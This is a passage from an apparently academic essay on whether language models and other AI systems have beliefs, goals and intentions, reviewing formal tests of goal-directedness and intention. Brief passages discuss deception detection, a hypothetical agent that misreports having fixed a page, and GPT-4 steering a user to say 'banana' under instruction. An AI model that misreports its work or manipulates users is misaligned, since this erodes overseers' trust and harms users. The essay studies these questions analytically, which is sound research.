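The phrase leaves the standard open to argument, so someone could set it high enough to exclude the thermostat and still admit the Go program. But "if" and "only if" together rule out extra conditions, such as a living body or an ability to do many unrelated things. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) point out in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* that interpretationism allows very simple creatures to have beliefs and desires, and differs sharply from views on which these require consciousness,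 sentience or intelligence. Other philosophers want more than good predictions. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examine a model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act.

The philosopher David Chalmers uses the same predictive method to make a weaker claim. He says that a system has a quasi-belief if it behaves as though it believed something, and he leaves open whether this is a real belief. Someone who agrees with John Searle that running a program is never enough for understanding can therefore still accept that AlphaGo has the quasi-belief that a group of stones is safe.

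For many purposes, the weaker claim that a system has quasi-beliefs is enough. An engineer who wants to know whether a software agent is about to delete the wrong folder needs to know which folder it treats as the right one, and its quasi-beliefs are enough to establish that. Whether the agent deserves blame, however, may depend on whether it has real beliefs. A critic who reserves the word "agent" for systems with real beliefs can also accept that a system has quasi-beliefs and still deny that it is an agent.

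### A test on language models

Interpretationists and Chalmers both require the ascriptions to predict behaviour well, and in September 2026 Smolin and Wilder tested whether they do for language models. They used 500 cases of each of three kinds, and each case had an unknown with two possible answers: whether a patient with a given profile has chronic kidney disease, whether a certain player in a transcript of Werewolf (a game in which players try to identify hidden enemies) is a werewolf, or whether the average response in a social-science experiment will be higher in condition A than in condition B.

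They put 16 separate prompts about each case to each of nine models. Three prompts asked how likely the event was, as a number, on a five-point scale or as a choice among ranges. The other thirteen asked for a decision. One was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient, and twelve gave a rule for choosing. One rule might be to screen if the probability of disease was at least 20 per cent. Another might be to treat missing a case as four times as bad as a needless test, or to consider a bet that won four points if the patient had the disease and lost one if he didn't. These three are equivalent for anyone who maximises expected value. If p is the probability of disease, the bet is worth taking when 4p exceeds 1 − p, or when p is above 20 per cent.

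If the model has a degree of belief about the patient, a single number should account for all 16 answers. Smolin and Wilder inferred that number from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For a yes-or-no decision they assumed:

logit Pr(yes | z) = α + β × logit(z)

Here z is the inferred degree of belief, between 0 and 1, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). α and β are estimated by fitting the formula to other cases, and β must be positive so that a stronger belief always makes "yes" more likely. For example, if β is 2 and α is 2.77, a model would output "yes" about 16 per cent of the time when z is 0.1, 50 per cent when z is 0.2, and 94 per cent when z is 0.5.

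The formula's simplicity is important because a single number can in principle encode any behaviour if the decoding rule is complicated enough, and the "belief" would then be as empty as the lectern's. Smolin and Wilder also tried a more flexible curve and a second hidden number, but neither improved the predictions.

They predicted the thirteen decisions from the three likelihood answers, and the answers from the decisions. For capable models the concordance, which is the share of pairs of cases that the predictions put in the right order, was about 0.8 to 0.95. Guessing would give 0.5. The predictions explained about 60 to 90 per cent of the variance in the answers. Results were much worse for weaker models, which were also more affected by wording. They often needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to take an equivalent action that the prompt did not describe as a bet. This effect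 had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

A harder version of the test fitted the formula without an entire form of question or subject, or both. For example, one might fit it to kidney patients and Werewolf, then use it on the experiments. Predictions stayed accurate for the most capable models but got worse for weaker ones. The best models' beliefs were also fairly easy to find out. Asking once for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the predictive performance of a belief inferred from all the other answers.

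This is good evidence that capable language models have at least quasi-beliefs about such matters. It leaves open whether they have beliefs in a fuller sense, and Smolin and Wilder say that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny it. The test covers only one-off decisions about unknowns with two possible answers, which are a small part of what people use these models for. It also provides almost no evidence about desire. The prompts specified what to aim for and how bad each mistake would be, so the results can't show what a model would pursue without being given a goal.

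The better performance of capable models also does not show that a system must be general to have beliefs. A simple calculator that estimated a patient's risk of kidney disease and compared it with any threshold it was given would produce almost perfectly predictable answers. Its inability to play the game Werewolf well would not make its decisions about kidney disease any less coherent.

### Beliefs that change with context and role-play

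Smolin and Wilder kept the facts of each case fixed and changed only the question. Outside an experiment, the surrounding text changes too, and a model's apparent beliefs may change with it. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) adopt Dennett's approach and agree that it often helps. For example, a programmer who realises that Google's Gemini "thinks" he is using one software tool when he is using another knows what to add to his prompt. But they argue that ascribing beliefs and goals to a language model can be much harder than ascribing them to a person or an animal.

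Part of the trouble is that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. Suppose a user tells a model that a company has moved its head office to Leeds, and the model repeats this to the next person who asks. The model may believe the user, it may be playing along with what it treats as a story, or it may be misleading the second person about what it believes. An investigator would normally tell these explanations apart by changing the circumstances and seeing what the model says. But a language model receives the new circumstances as more text, which may change the belief or start another role.

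Goals are no easier to ascribe than beliefs. An observer can usually assume that an animal is concerned with feeding, fleeing, fighting or mating, and can then infer from its behaviour what it believes about food or danger. Smith and colleagues point out that nobody knows which drives, if any, to assume in a language model. One candidate is to reduce the error that its training penalised, but they doubt that this is a goal in the psychological sense, just as animals don't think about their genetic fitness. When both beliefs and goals are unknown, many combinations of them fit the same behaviour.

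People's actions often show what they really believe. A man who insists that a safe is empty but comes back at night to open it does not believe what he said. A model that only converses can contradict itself, but it does nothing else that would show which statement it believes. Smith and colleagues suggest that agents able to run programs and use tools may provide better evidence. If an agent reports that it has repaired the invoice page but keeps searching for the fault, its users have a reason to doubt the report.

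Smolin and Wilder found a milder form of the same instability without any role-play. They had two models reason about each case several times from the same starting text and, after each piece of reasoning, asked several times for a probability. About half the variation in the answers to a case depended on which piece of reasoning came before. Answers given after one piece of reasoning helped to predict those given after another, but answers given after the same reasoning were generally better predictors. An observer should therefore often ascribe a belief to a model in the middle of a particular conversation, and be slower to ascribe it to the model in general. This variation doesn't show that the models lack beliefs, since people also change their minds as they think.

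AlphaGo presents none of these difficulties. Everyone knows it is playing to win, the board contains all the information it uses, and each move either helps it win or doesn't. The intentional stance therefore applies more clearly to this narrow program than to a language model that can discuss almost anything. A language-model agent working on the invoice page falls between the two. Its instructions suggest a goal and its edits can be compared with its reports, but the text it reads as it works may still change what it appears to believe.

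## Formal tests for agents and goals

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's choice between stances into a calculation of whether a goal explains a system's behaviour better than a simple rule does. The calculation needs only a record of the system's inputs and outputs, so an observer can use it without knowing what the system is for.

### Agent or device

To describe a system as a device, the observer states a rule that takes inputs to outputs, such as "if there is a wall ahead, turn right". To describe it as an agent, the observer names a goal and works out which actions would serve it best. Orseau and colleagues give the two kinds of description equal odds at the start. They then apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

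P(agent | behaviour) = G / (G + D)

G is the probability of the observed actions if the system is an agent, averaged over all the goals the observer considers. D is their probability if the system is a device, averaged over all the rules the observer considers. Because of the averaging, an observer who considers many goals or rules can give each one only a little weight, and needs more evidence before any of them becomes clearly more probable than the rest.

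They first discuss three cases informally, using the same comparison of description lengths that separates a Go program from a river. A falling stone is a device because Newton's laws predict its parabolic path, which a wish to reach the ground would not. The thermostat is again a borderline case. AlphaGo's policy network, which proposes moves, counts as an agent even without the search procedure. It only reacts to the board, so a system can pass this test without planning.

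Suppose a system takes ten steps, choosing among four actions each time, and the observer considers four goals. The system meets only two situations, five times each, and always takes the same action in a given situation, so a simple rule fits its behaviour perfectly.

The observer starts with no idea what the system does in either situation, so the system's first response in each has a probability of 1/4. Each repeat makes another more likely, and the formula gives 2/5, 3/6, 4/7 and 5/8 for the next four responses. Multiplying the five probabilities gives 1/56. For both situations together, D is 1/56 × 1/56, or 1/3,136.

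Suppose every step was the single best one for one of the four goals. Orseau and colleagues allow an agent to make mistakes at an unknown rate, and treat every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Every number of best steps from zero to ten is then equally likely, so ten out of ten has a probability of 1/11. The observer gave this goal a weight of 1/4, which makes G about 1/44 if the other goals fit badly. The probability that the system is an agent is (1/44) / (1/44 + 1/3,136), or about 0.99.

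If only five of the ten steps were best for each goal, the probability that the system is an agent falls to about 0.005. Five out of ten also has a probability of 1/11, but it can happen in 252 different orders, and at each of the other five steps the system had three inferior actions to choose from. G is therefore 1/11 × 1/252 × 1/3^5, or 1/673,596. Even a single departure from the best route to one goal lowers that probability from 0.99 to 0.70, and two departures lower it to 0.15.

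Small mistakes matter this much only because a perfect rule is available as an alternative explanation. Orseau and colleagues also tried the method on longer journeys, which they designed themselves, by moving a triangle around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons as the possible goals. When the triangle went in circles for 25 steps, the probability of an agent was about four in a billion. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds favoured an agent by more than 900 to 1. A clumsy trip to the blue balloon, which took 66 steps instead of 36, favoured an agent by nearly 100,000 to 1, because that balloon was very hard to reach by reacting only to the nearest square. The method classified wall-following as the behaviour of a device, since a rule for turning at walls covers everything the triangle did without supposing that it wanted to avoid them.

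Two other journeys show how much the result depends on the hypotheses the observer allows. When the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another, the method favoured a device until Orseau and colleagues added the possibility that an agent changes its goal. When the triangle wandered at random for 100 steps, the probability of a device was 0.92. Neither description fitted well, but the formula has to divide all the probability between them.

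The result also depends on the list of candidate goals. In the ten-step example, an observer with 400 candidate goals instead of four would give the right one a weight of 1/400. If none of the extra goals fitted, the probability of an agent would drop from 0.99 to 0.42. Ten more steps of the same kind would raise it to 0.91.

The most general version of the method has a subtler problem. It considers every rule that a computer could follow, including programs that plan towards a goal, so the device description can never do much worse than the agent description. Orseau and colleagues could penalise rules that take a long time to compute, but if agents can plan without a similar penalty, everything may look like an agent. They suggest compensating with a heavier penalty on complicated goals. They accept that the verdict is relative to the observer, and call it a subjective probability.

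### How much a goal helps prediction

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) place systems on a scale instead of classifying each as an agent or a device. They measure how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a given goal than by assuming it chooses at random.

Their example is a mouse with a block of cheese somewhere to its left or right. Say that it moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. For every possible success rate, the observer works out the most random behaviour that would achieve it, so as to assume nothing about the mouse except its goal and its competence. The observer then picks the version that best predicts the real mouse:

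MEG = average of [ln(q) − ln(1/n)]

MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. In the formula, q is the probability that the chosen version gives to the action the mouse actually takes, n is the number of available actions, and ln is the natural logarithm. If there are several decisions, their contributions are added together. The best version for this mouse gives probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, so the average of ln(q) is 0.8 × ln(0.8) + 0.2 × ln(0.2), or −0.50. Random choice between two actions gives ln(1/n), which is ln(0.5), or −0.69. The mouse's score is the difference between these two values, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0.

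A mouse that ran away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time would also score 0.19, because its behaviour would be just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases. They also prove that doubling all the utilities leaves the score unchanged, and that a system scores zero for a goal it cannot affect.

A thermostat that always makes the better choice between on and off gets its maximum score, 0.69 per decision. An opening move in Go, with 361 points to choose from, could score as much as 5.89, so a strong program can far outscore the thermostat over a game. The thermostat was a borderline case for Orseau and colleagues because a simple rule described it as well as a goal did. It is no longer borderline for MacDermott and colleagues, who compare the goal only with random choice. Their score can therefore show that the thermostat did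 not heat the room by accident, but not that it does anything more than react.

In their experiments, a simulated system had to reach a corner of a 4-by-10 grid while a wind sometimes pushed it towards a cliff. Its score fell towards zero as they made more of its moves random. The score also fell when they enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four, even though the system still behaved perfectly, because success is weaker evidence of a goal when there are more ways to succeed. When they instead searched for the goal that best fitted the system's behaviour, the score stayed high. The system always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked as though its goal was to reach only those.

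The observer also has to decide which outcomes to consider. Any system that always responds the same way can get a maximum score for the "goal" of doing exactly what it does, so it would be pointless to measure how goal-directed a language model is towards producing its own text. For an agent that repairs software, a more sensible outcome is whether the invoice page works. If the observer overlooks the outcome the system is pursuing, the score may be misleadingly low.

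Scores also apply only to the conditions in which the observer watched the system. Two systems that differ in a single early move may end up in different parts of a grid and get very different scores. Deliberately changing the conditions would help separate real goals from coincidental ones. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) builds this idea into its definition of agents as, roughly, systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions affected the world differently.

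An ordinary thermostat seems to fail that condition on its own. If an electrician connected it to a cooler, it would still switch on when the room was cold and make the room colder. A trained Go network that no longer learns would also fail if the referee began awarding games to the player with less territory. A program that could relearn Go under the new rule would pass, even if it could learn nothing else.

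### Effort and ability

A mouse that seldom reaches the cheese may not want it much, or it may have a poor sense of smell. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two by comparing a system's performance with what its own abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (attainable − random)

If random behaviour earns 10 points, the system earns 40, and full use of its abilities would earn 50, its score is (40 − 10) / (50 − 10), or 0.75. A weak system can score 1 by using all its abilities. A thermostat would score 1 whenever it worked, since it has no other abilities to use, and so would a Go program that searched as well as it could and still lost.

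Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. The models worked with three to five simulated blocks, each 5 to 10 centimetres high. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure the blocks as often as it liked, but every reading contained random error. In another, it was given the heights and had to work out how to divide the blocks into two towers as close in height as possible. A longer version also required building the towers, while the software replaced about one action in five with a random one and inserted irrelevant Wikipedia passages just as often. In the hardest version, the model had to measure the blocks as well.

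Everitt and colleagues estimated the attainable score by testing each skill separately. For example, they asked a model to estimate just the height of one block, and recorded its error. They then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size but always chose the blocks that seemed best. They used the height of the simulated tower as the attainable score.

Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they measured too little. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was one part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several readings, and then built a poor pair of towers without taking any more. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and their shortfall was small enough that it could be due to chance.

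High ability did not guarantee a high score. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building specified towers, but they did no better than other models when they also had to work out which towers to build. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects a fairly stable property of each model. Everitt and colleagues also varied the instructions for Gemini 2.0 Flash on the two-block task. Telling it to "really go for it" improved the towers, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement the model performed well below its ability.

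The method's weakest part is its estimate of what a model can attain. If a model also made too little effort on the separate skills, so that the estimate came out at 40 instead of 50, it would score 1 while leaving the same ability unused. Everitt and colleagues assume that short tasks require less persistence than long ones. Their results give this some support, because performance dropped in the longer tasks, and a check on the Gemini models showed that the amount of text to read was not usually the main reason.

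The scores also measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its prompt. A model whose developers trained it to finish quickly may take too few measurements, in which case a low score reflects a competing goal rather than a lack of one. Much stronger models have since replaced all eight, so the method is now more interesting than the ranking.

### Beliefs inside a model

Behaviour that looks aimless may make sense given what a system believes. A man who wants to reach the station may walk away from it because he thinks it is on the other side of town. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) combined behavioural tests with an attempt to read such beliefs from inside a language model in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. They gave OpenAI's openly available GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid, between 7 and 15 squares across, and had it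 move one square at a time towards a goal.

The model could see the whole map. In earlier trials, Arghal and colleagues had hidden parts of it, and the models they tried, including the more powerful GPT-5.1-Thinking, needlessly retraced their steps. That made it hard to tell whether the models lacked ability or goal-directedness. Everitt and colleagues had tried to solve the same problem by testing skills separately.

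With the full map, the model chose an optimal move about 97 per cent of the time on the smallest grids and 79 per cent on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When there was a key but no door, it still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves took it towards the key. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned in training to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in the prompt.

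To read the model's beliefs, Arghal and colleagues trained a small separate network, called a probe, to infer what was on each square from the model's internal activity. The probe identified about 70 to 75 per cent of squares correctly. It located walls imprecisely, but on average it placed the model and the goal less than two squares from their true positions. The researchers then worked out the best moves on this decoded map and compared them with the model's actual moves.

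On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were best according to the decoded map. Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, 57.9 per cent were best on the decoded map. A purely behavioural test would count all these mistakes against the model, although a system that wanted to reach the goal but had slightly misplaced it would make the same moves. The behavioural and internal evidence agree that the model generally heads for the goal, and many of its errors are consistent with an imprecise internal map.

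The agreement is weaker than those averages suggest. The real grid predicted about 87 per cent of the model's moves, more than the decoded map did. Some of the matches must also be due to chance. In mazes with no loops, the decoded map accounted for only 37.4 per cent of the mistakes, and a map that pointed in a random direction would account for about a quarter. Arghal and colleagues got a better fit than the real grid by allowing several possible positions for the model and the goal, but every extra position makes a match easier to get.

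A different probe looked for plans. From the model's activity after it had finished reasoning, the probe recovered the next move 66.5 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Longer plans were easier to recover from activity before the reasoning began than from activity after it ended, though the probe got a sequence of five moves right only 7.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.1 per cent for guessing.

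A model may not use a belief that can be found in its activity. Arghal and colleagues tested this by replacing some of the model's activity with activity from a version of the grid where the model or the goal was in a different place. Altering one layer at the points where the probe had read the map had no effect. The model's choices changed only when they altered every layer at once, either where the model read the grid or just before it gave its move. They leave the causal link as an open problem.

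### Goals out of reach and goals of any grain

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively. Some of their examples involve goals that a system cannot influence, so all its behaviour looks equally good. In a grid with no cheese, random wandering is as good a way of getting cheese as a determined search. Behaviour also makes no difference to the outcome for a stone that craves cheese but cannot move, or for a mouse that wants to reach a black hole when every path leads into it.

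MacDermott and colleagues' measure gives a score of zero when a system cannot affect the outcome. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that zero is then also the highest possible score, so all behaviours still score the same. They are right, but this is a serious problem only if the score is meant to show how much a system wants something. MacDermott and colleagues treat it as a measure of evidence. If a grid contains no cheese, someone who records only whether a mouse gets cheese has no evidence of whether the mouse is seeking it, even though the mouse may be searching hard. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) gives a similar reason for not relying on behaviour alone, since a brain does not lose its capacity for agency when the body cannot carry out its intentions.

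Rajcic and Søgaard allow that Everitt and colleagues' measure could in theory deal with unreachable goals, because it compares each system with the best that system could do. The measure works when a system can partly achieve its goal. If random behaviour earns 10 points and a weak system earns 20, which is the most it can earn, the weak system scores 1 even though a stronger system might earn 50. But the stone cannot do better than random, so its score would be (10 − 10) / (10 − 10), which is undefined. An undefined score does not classify the stone as goal-directed, but it does not show that the stone has no goal either.

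Their objection about grain is that observers can describe the same goal more or less finely, and comparing a system with its own abilities does not answer it. A mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. A tennis player may want to win, or to win within a certain time. Everitt and colleagues have to choose a scoring rule before they can calculate anything. In the cliff experiment, a narrower goal than the official one fitted the system's behaviour better.

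Observers can settle many questions of this kind by experiment, for example by replacing the cheese with bread or giving a Go program a choice between a safe one-point win and a risky thirty-point win. After any finite number of trials, however, some possible goals will still differ only in situations that nobody has tried. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an internal model of the world guides a system's behaviour, and derive mathematical bounds on what an observer can predict about the system in new surroundings from its past behaviour alone.

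Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a network will reveal its goals. They trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained other programs to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. These programs did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks can embody the same goal in too many ways for it to be recognisable, though they concede that the programs may have been unsuited to the job. The experiment is evidence against a universal goal detector, but it has less force against Arghal and colleagues, who examined the activity of a single model and looked for its beliefs about a particular grid.

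Other agents complicate the calculation further. If two mice race for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what the other will do, and the calculation grows exponentially with the number of decisions. Rajcic and Søgaard therefore recommend watching how systems behave in realistic simulations, without trying to attribute a definite goal to each. They say a goal-directedness score measures how well a system fits the observer's chosen model, and David Abel and colleagues make a comparable claim about agency in general.

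Orseau and colleagues would not object to that description, since their definition was relative from the start. A relative score is still not arbitrary, because two observers who agree on the goals, the rules and their weights will calculate the same probability from the same record. Observers who disagree about whether a system is an agent can at least find out which of their assumptions is responsible.

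### Breadth as a separate matter

None of these tests requires broad abilities. The mouse only has to choose between left and right, and AlphaGo's policy network counts as an agent although it can only play Go.

A system that could pursue many goals is, if anything, harder to identify as an agent. With only 400 candidate goals, ten perfect steps left the probability that the system was an agent below one half, and a language-model agent might be pursuing any of thousands. Written instructions shorten the list only if the observer assumes the system is following them.

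*Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of the criteria in use, finds that "agent" still has no standard meaning, so no agreed definition settles whether breadth of ability should count. The survey groups the existing tests under five headings. One includes goal-directed behaviour, and another, learning and adaptation, includes generality. One scale of generality in the survey begins with an agent that has mastered a single task, such as one game, and cannot transfer its skill even to closely related tasks.

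## Functional definitions of intention, in philosophy, computer science and law

Measures of goal-directedness assess how well a goal explains what a system does, but having a goal is not the same as having an intention. A student may want to pass her exam and believe that studying tonight would help, yet not intend to study tonight, because she hasn't decided whether to study or go to the cinema.

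### What an intention adds to belief and desire

In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman distinguishes intention from desire by what changes once a person decides. Suppose a student wants both to study and to see a film this evening, and decides to study. She then has to work out details such as where to sit and which chapters to read first, and she rules out options that conflict with studying. She may still want to see the film, since conflicting desires aren't irrational, but she can't sensibly intend to be in both places at once. She also doesn't reconsider her decision each time her phone buzzes, although she would if her sister had an accident.

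Bratman thinks people need such commitments because they have little time to deliberate and must coordinate with others and with their own later selves. A friend who knows the student will be in the library can arrange to meet her there, which he couldn't do if she decided afresh every minute.

The thermostat fills none of these roles. It doesn't have to work out how to respond to a cold room, because its wiring fixes the response. It has no plan that other options could conflict with, and because it never deliberates, it can't resist reconsidering a decision.

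AlphaGo compares many options but commits to very little. Its search may favour a long attack on one group of stones, but it searches again after the opponent's reply and drops the attack if another move now looks slightly better. It can reuse results from the earlier search, but only as evidence about which moves are good, not as a decision to carry out. It keeps the aim of winning for the whole game only because it has no way to give it up.

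A language-model agent can fill all three roles, at least in part. For example, it might write in its notes that it will repair the invoice page by replacing a faulty date function. Because of that note, it then has further problems to solve, such as finding every other page that uses the function, and it may reject a change that would interfere with the repair. How firmly it sticks to its aims has to be tested by experiment.

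Gervais and Nay describe one such experiment in *The Phantom Agent*, a 2026 law article. An AI agent had to build a small web server with a login system while the researchers' software introduced faults of four kinds, such as missing components and corrupted settings. The agent sometimes gave up, but in 50 trials it never switched to a different objective. It rarely just repeated a failed command. It finished most often when all four kinds of fault occurred together, because it then abandoned its tools and tried something different.

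This is some evidence of persistence, though 50 trials without a switch are compatible with a true switching rate of up to about 6 per cent. Claude Code, an AI system, designed and ran the experiment and made the first evaluation of the results, with little human direction. The objective came from the instructions, and the agent kept to it while readily dropping its own methods. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the agent sticks to an assigned goal than that it commits to its own plans.

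### Choice with commitment

*Intention is Choice with Commitment* (1990), by the computer scientists Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque, defines commitment in logical terms. It begins with the example of a household robot that agrees to fetch a beer and then does something else. After repairs, the robot brings the beer even though its owner has told it not to bother. After more repairs, it smashes the last bottle on the way and explains that it may drop a task that has become impossible.

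On their definition, an agent has a persistent goal if three conditions hold:

- It believes that the goal has not yet been achieved.
- It has chosen to bring about a future in which the goal is achieved.
- It will keep to that choice until it believes that the goal has been achieved or never can be.

Intending an action means, roughly, having a persistent goal of doing it knowingly, so doing it by accident doesn't count. The first robot fails the third condition. The second needs an extra clause that lets it drop the goal when the reason for it disappears, such as when the owner no longer wants the beer. The third can't consistently choose both to deliver the beer and to smash the only bottle.

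If we ascribe beliefs as generously as McCarthy did, even a thermostat comes close to having a persistent goal. It "believes" the room is too cold and calls for heat until it "believes" otherwise. If the boiler breaks, the thermostat keeps calling for heat indefinitely, because it can't form the belief that the room will never be warm. Persistence therefore isn't enough to distinguish intention unless the system also has plans to fill in and options to rule out.

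Some later programs store their beliefs, desires and intentions explicitly. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues point out in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty* (2023) that an investigator can find out whether such a program intended some harm just by reading the intentions in its code. A trained neural network contains no such list, so an investigator has to infer its intentions, if it has any, from its choices. Cohen and Levesque's logic is poorly suited to this because it cannot express how much an agent values an outcome or what would have happened if the agent had acted differently, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018).

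### Intended results and side effects

Bratman compares two wartime pilots. One bombs a school because the children's deaths will terrify the enemy into surrender. The other bombs a munitions factory, knowing the blast will kill the children in the school next door. Both expect the deaths, but only the first has to work out how to cause them. The first would also reject any plan that might prompt the enemy to evacuate the school, whereas the second would have no reason to reject it.

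Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, turn this contrast into a calculation. They define the intention with which an agent acts, rather than its intentions for the future. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing that outcome under some other action would have made that action at least as good for the agent as the one it took.

In one of their examples, Bob sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire also destroys Alice's car. Suppose the payment is worth 100 to Bob, the loss of the garage −40, and the loss of the car −5. Lighting the fire is then worth 100 − 40 − 5 = 55, and not lighting it is worth 0. To find out what he intended, we keep the value of lighting the fire at 55 and guarantee one outcome at a time in the case where he doesn't light it.

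| Outcome guaranteed anyway | Value to Bob of not lighting the fire | Did he intend it? |
|---|---|---|
| He receives the insurance payment | 100 | Yes |
| The garage burns down | 55 | Yes |
| Alice's car is destroyed | −5 | No |

If the payment were coming anyway, Bob would have no reason to light the fire. He would also have no reason to light it if the garage were going to burn down anyway, since the payment and the damage to the car would follow. He therefore intends the burning as a means, although he dislikes it. But he would still have a reason to light the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so he does not intend the damage to the car.

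The rule needs correcting when an agent has several reasons to act. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis plants a bomb at a table where Rufus and Sibella are having lunch. Each death is worth 50 to him and the risk of prison subtracts 10, so planting the bomb is worth 90. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth only 50, and Louis would still plant the bomb to kill Sibella. Likewise, if Sibella were certain to die, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. The simple rule therefore implies that he intended neither death. The solution is to find the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed, would remove his reason to act. Guaranteeing both deaths makes doing nothing worth 100, so he intended both. The ruined tablecloth is not in the set because it makes no difference to his choice.

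Ward and colleagues apply the test to particular circumstances as well as to particular outcomes, so that it excludes results that come about by luck. In their example, a spy sends false signals to lead submarines into a minefield. Sometimes a signal doesn't arrive, and a submarine picks a direction at random and hits a mine. The spy wanted this to happen but did not intentionally cause it, because the signal had no effect.

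Ward and colleagues disagree with Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner mainly about luck of this kind. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first identify what an agent was trying to affect, then hold that it intended the best result it thought possible. Suppose a video service's algorithm earns most when a user falls asleep with the app running, but can't influence whether this happens. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, the algorithm intends the user to "watch" while asleep and doesn't intend the ordinary viewing it actually brings about. Ward and colleagues reach the more sensible conclusion that it intends the ordinary viewing and not the "watching" while asleep.

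Both definitions give awkward results for lottery tickets. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that theirs makes a man who buys a ticket intend to win the jackpot, when we would say he only hopes to. Ward and colleagues' definition similarly implies that he intended to win if he does win, since he wouldn't have bought the ticket if he were going to get the same prize anyway.

Whether an outcome counts as intended can also depend on which alternatives we compare. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner imagine a philanthropist who values schools and clinics equally. One programme would support five schools and four clinics, another two schools and five clinics, and each has an overhead of 1. He chooses the first, which is worth 5 + 4 − 1, or 8. If the five schools were guaranteed anyway, he would do better to switch to the second, which would then be worth 5 + 5 − 1, or 9. This seems to imply that he intended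 to help only the schools. But if we compare his choice only with doing nothing, he intended to help both. A person often has an obvious default, but it is less clear what a software agent would have done by default.

What an agent intends can also depend on how finely events are divided. Suppose a bystander diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where it hits one man and stops before it reaches five others. If the bystander thinks of the collision and the death as separate events, he intends the collision but not the death, since the trolley would have stopped even if the man had survived. If he can't imagine one without the other, he intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intention depends on the agent's model in this way. Investigators may not know which events a neural network represents separately.

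### Looking for intentions in behaviour

Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural version of their definition, for cases where nobody knows what a system believes or values. An investigator ensures that an outcome will happen whatever the system does, then watches whether the system changes its behaviour. Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions agree if the system always adapts in the best possible way and changes its behaviour only when this brings a strict improvement.

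They apply the behavioural version to published experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. Researchers trained one program on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they then put the coin directly in front of the program, it carried on to the end of the level, so it had not been moving right to get the coin. A program trained with the coin in many different places did stop for it, which is evidence that it intended to get the coin.

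Ward and colleagues then tried GPT-4, a language model from 2023, instructing it to make a user say "banana". When the user asked what to eat for breakfast, GPT-4 hinted at a long yellow fruit. When the question already mentioned a banana, it simply agreed that a banana was a good idea. When the question mentioned an apple instead, it still hinted at a banana. GPT-4 therefore behaved as though it intended the user to say "banana" but not "apple".

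In another trial, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused once the user added that he already knew how to make it. Applied literally, the definition implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest two other readings. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, or naming it may have led GPT-4 to give more weight to avoiding harm. In either case, the added sentence did more than tell GPT-4 what the user already knew, so a better test would also include a prompt that named the explosive without saying what the user knew. If GPT-4 refused that as well, its original refusal would not be evidence that it had intended to teach him.

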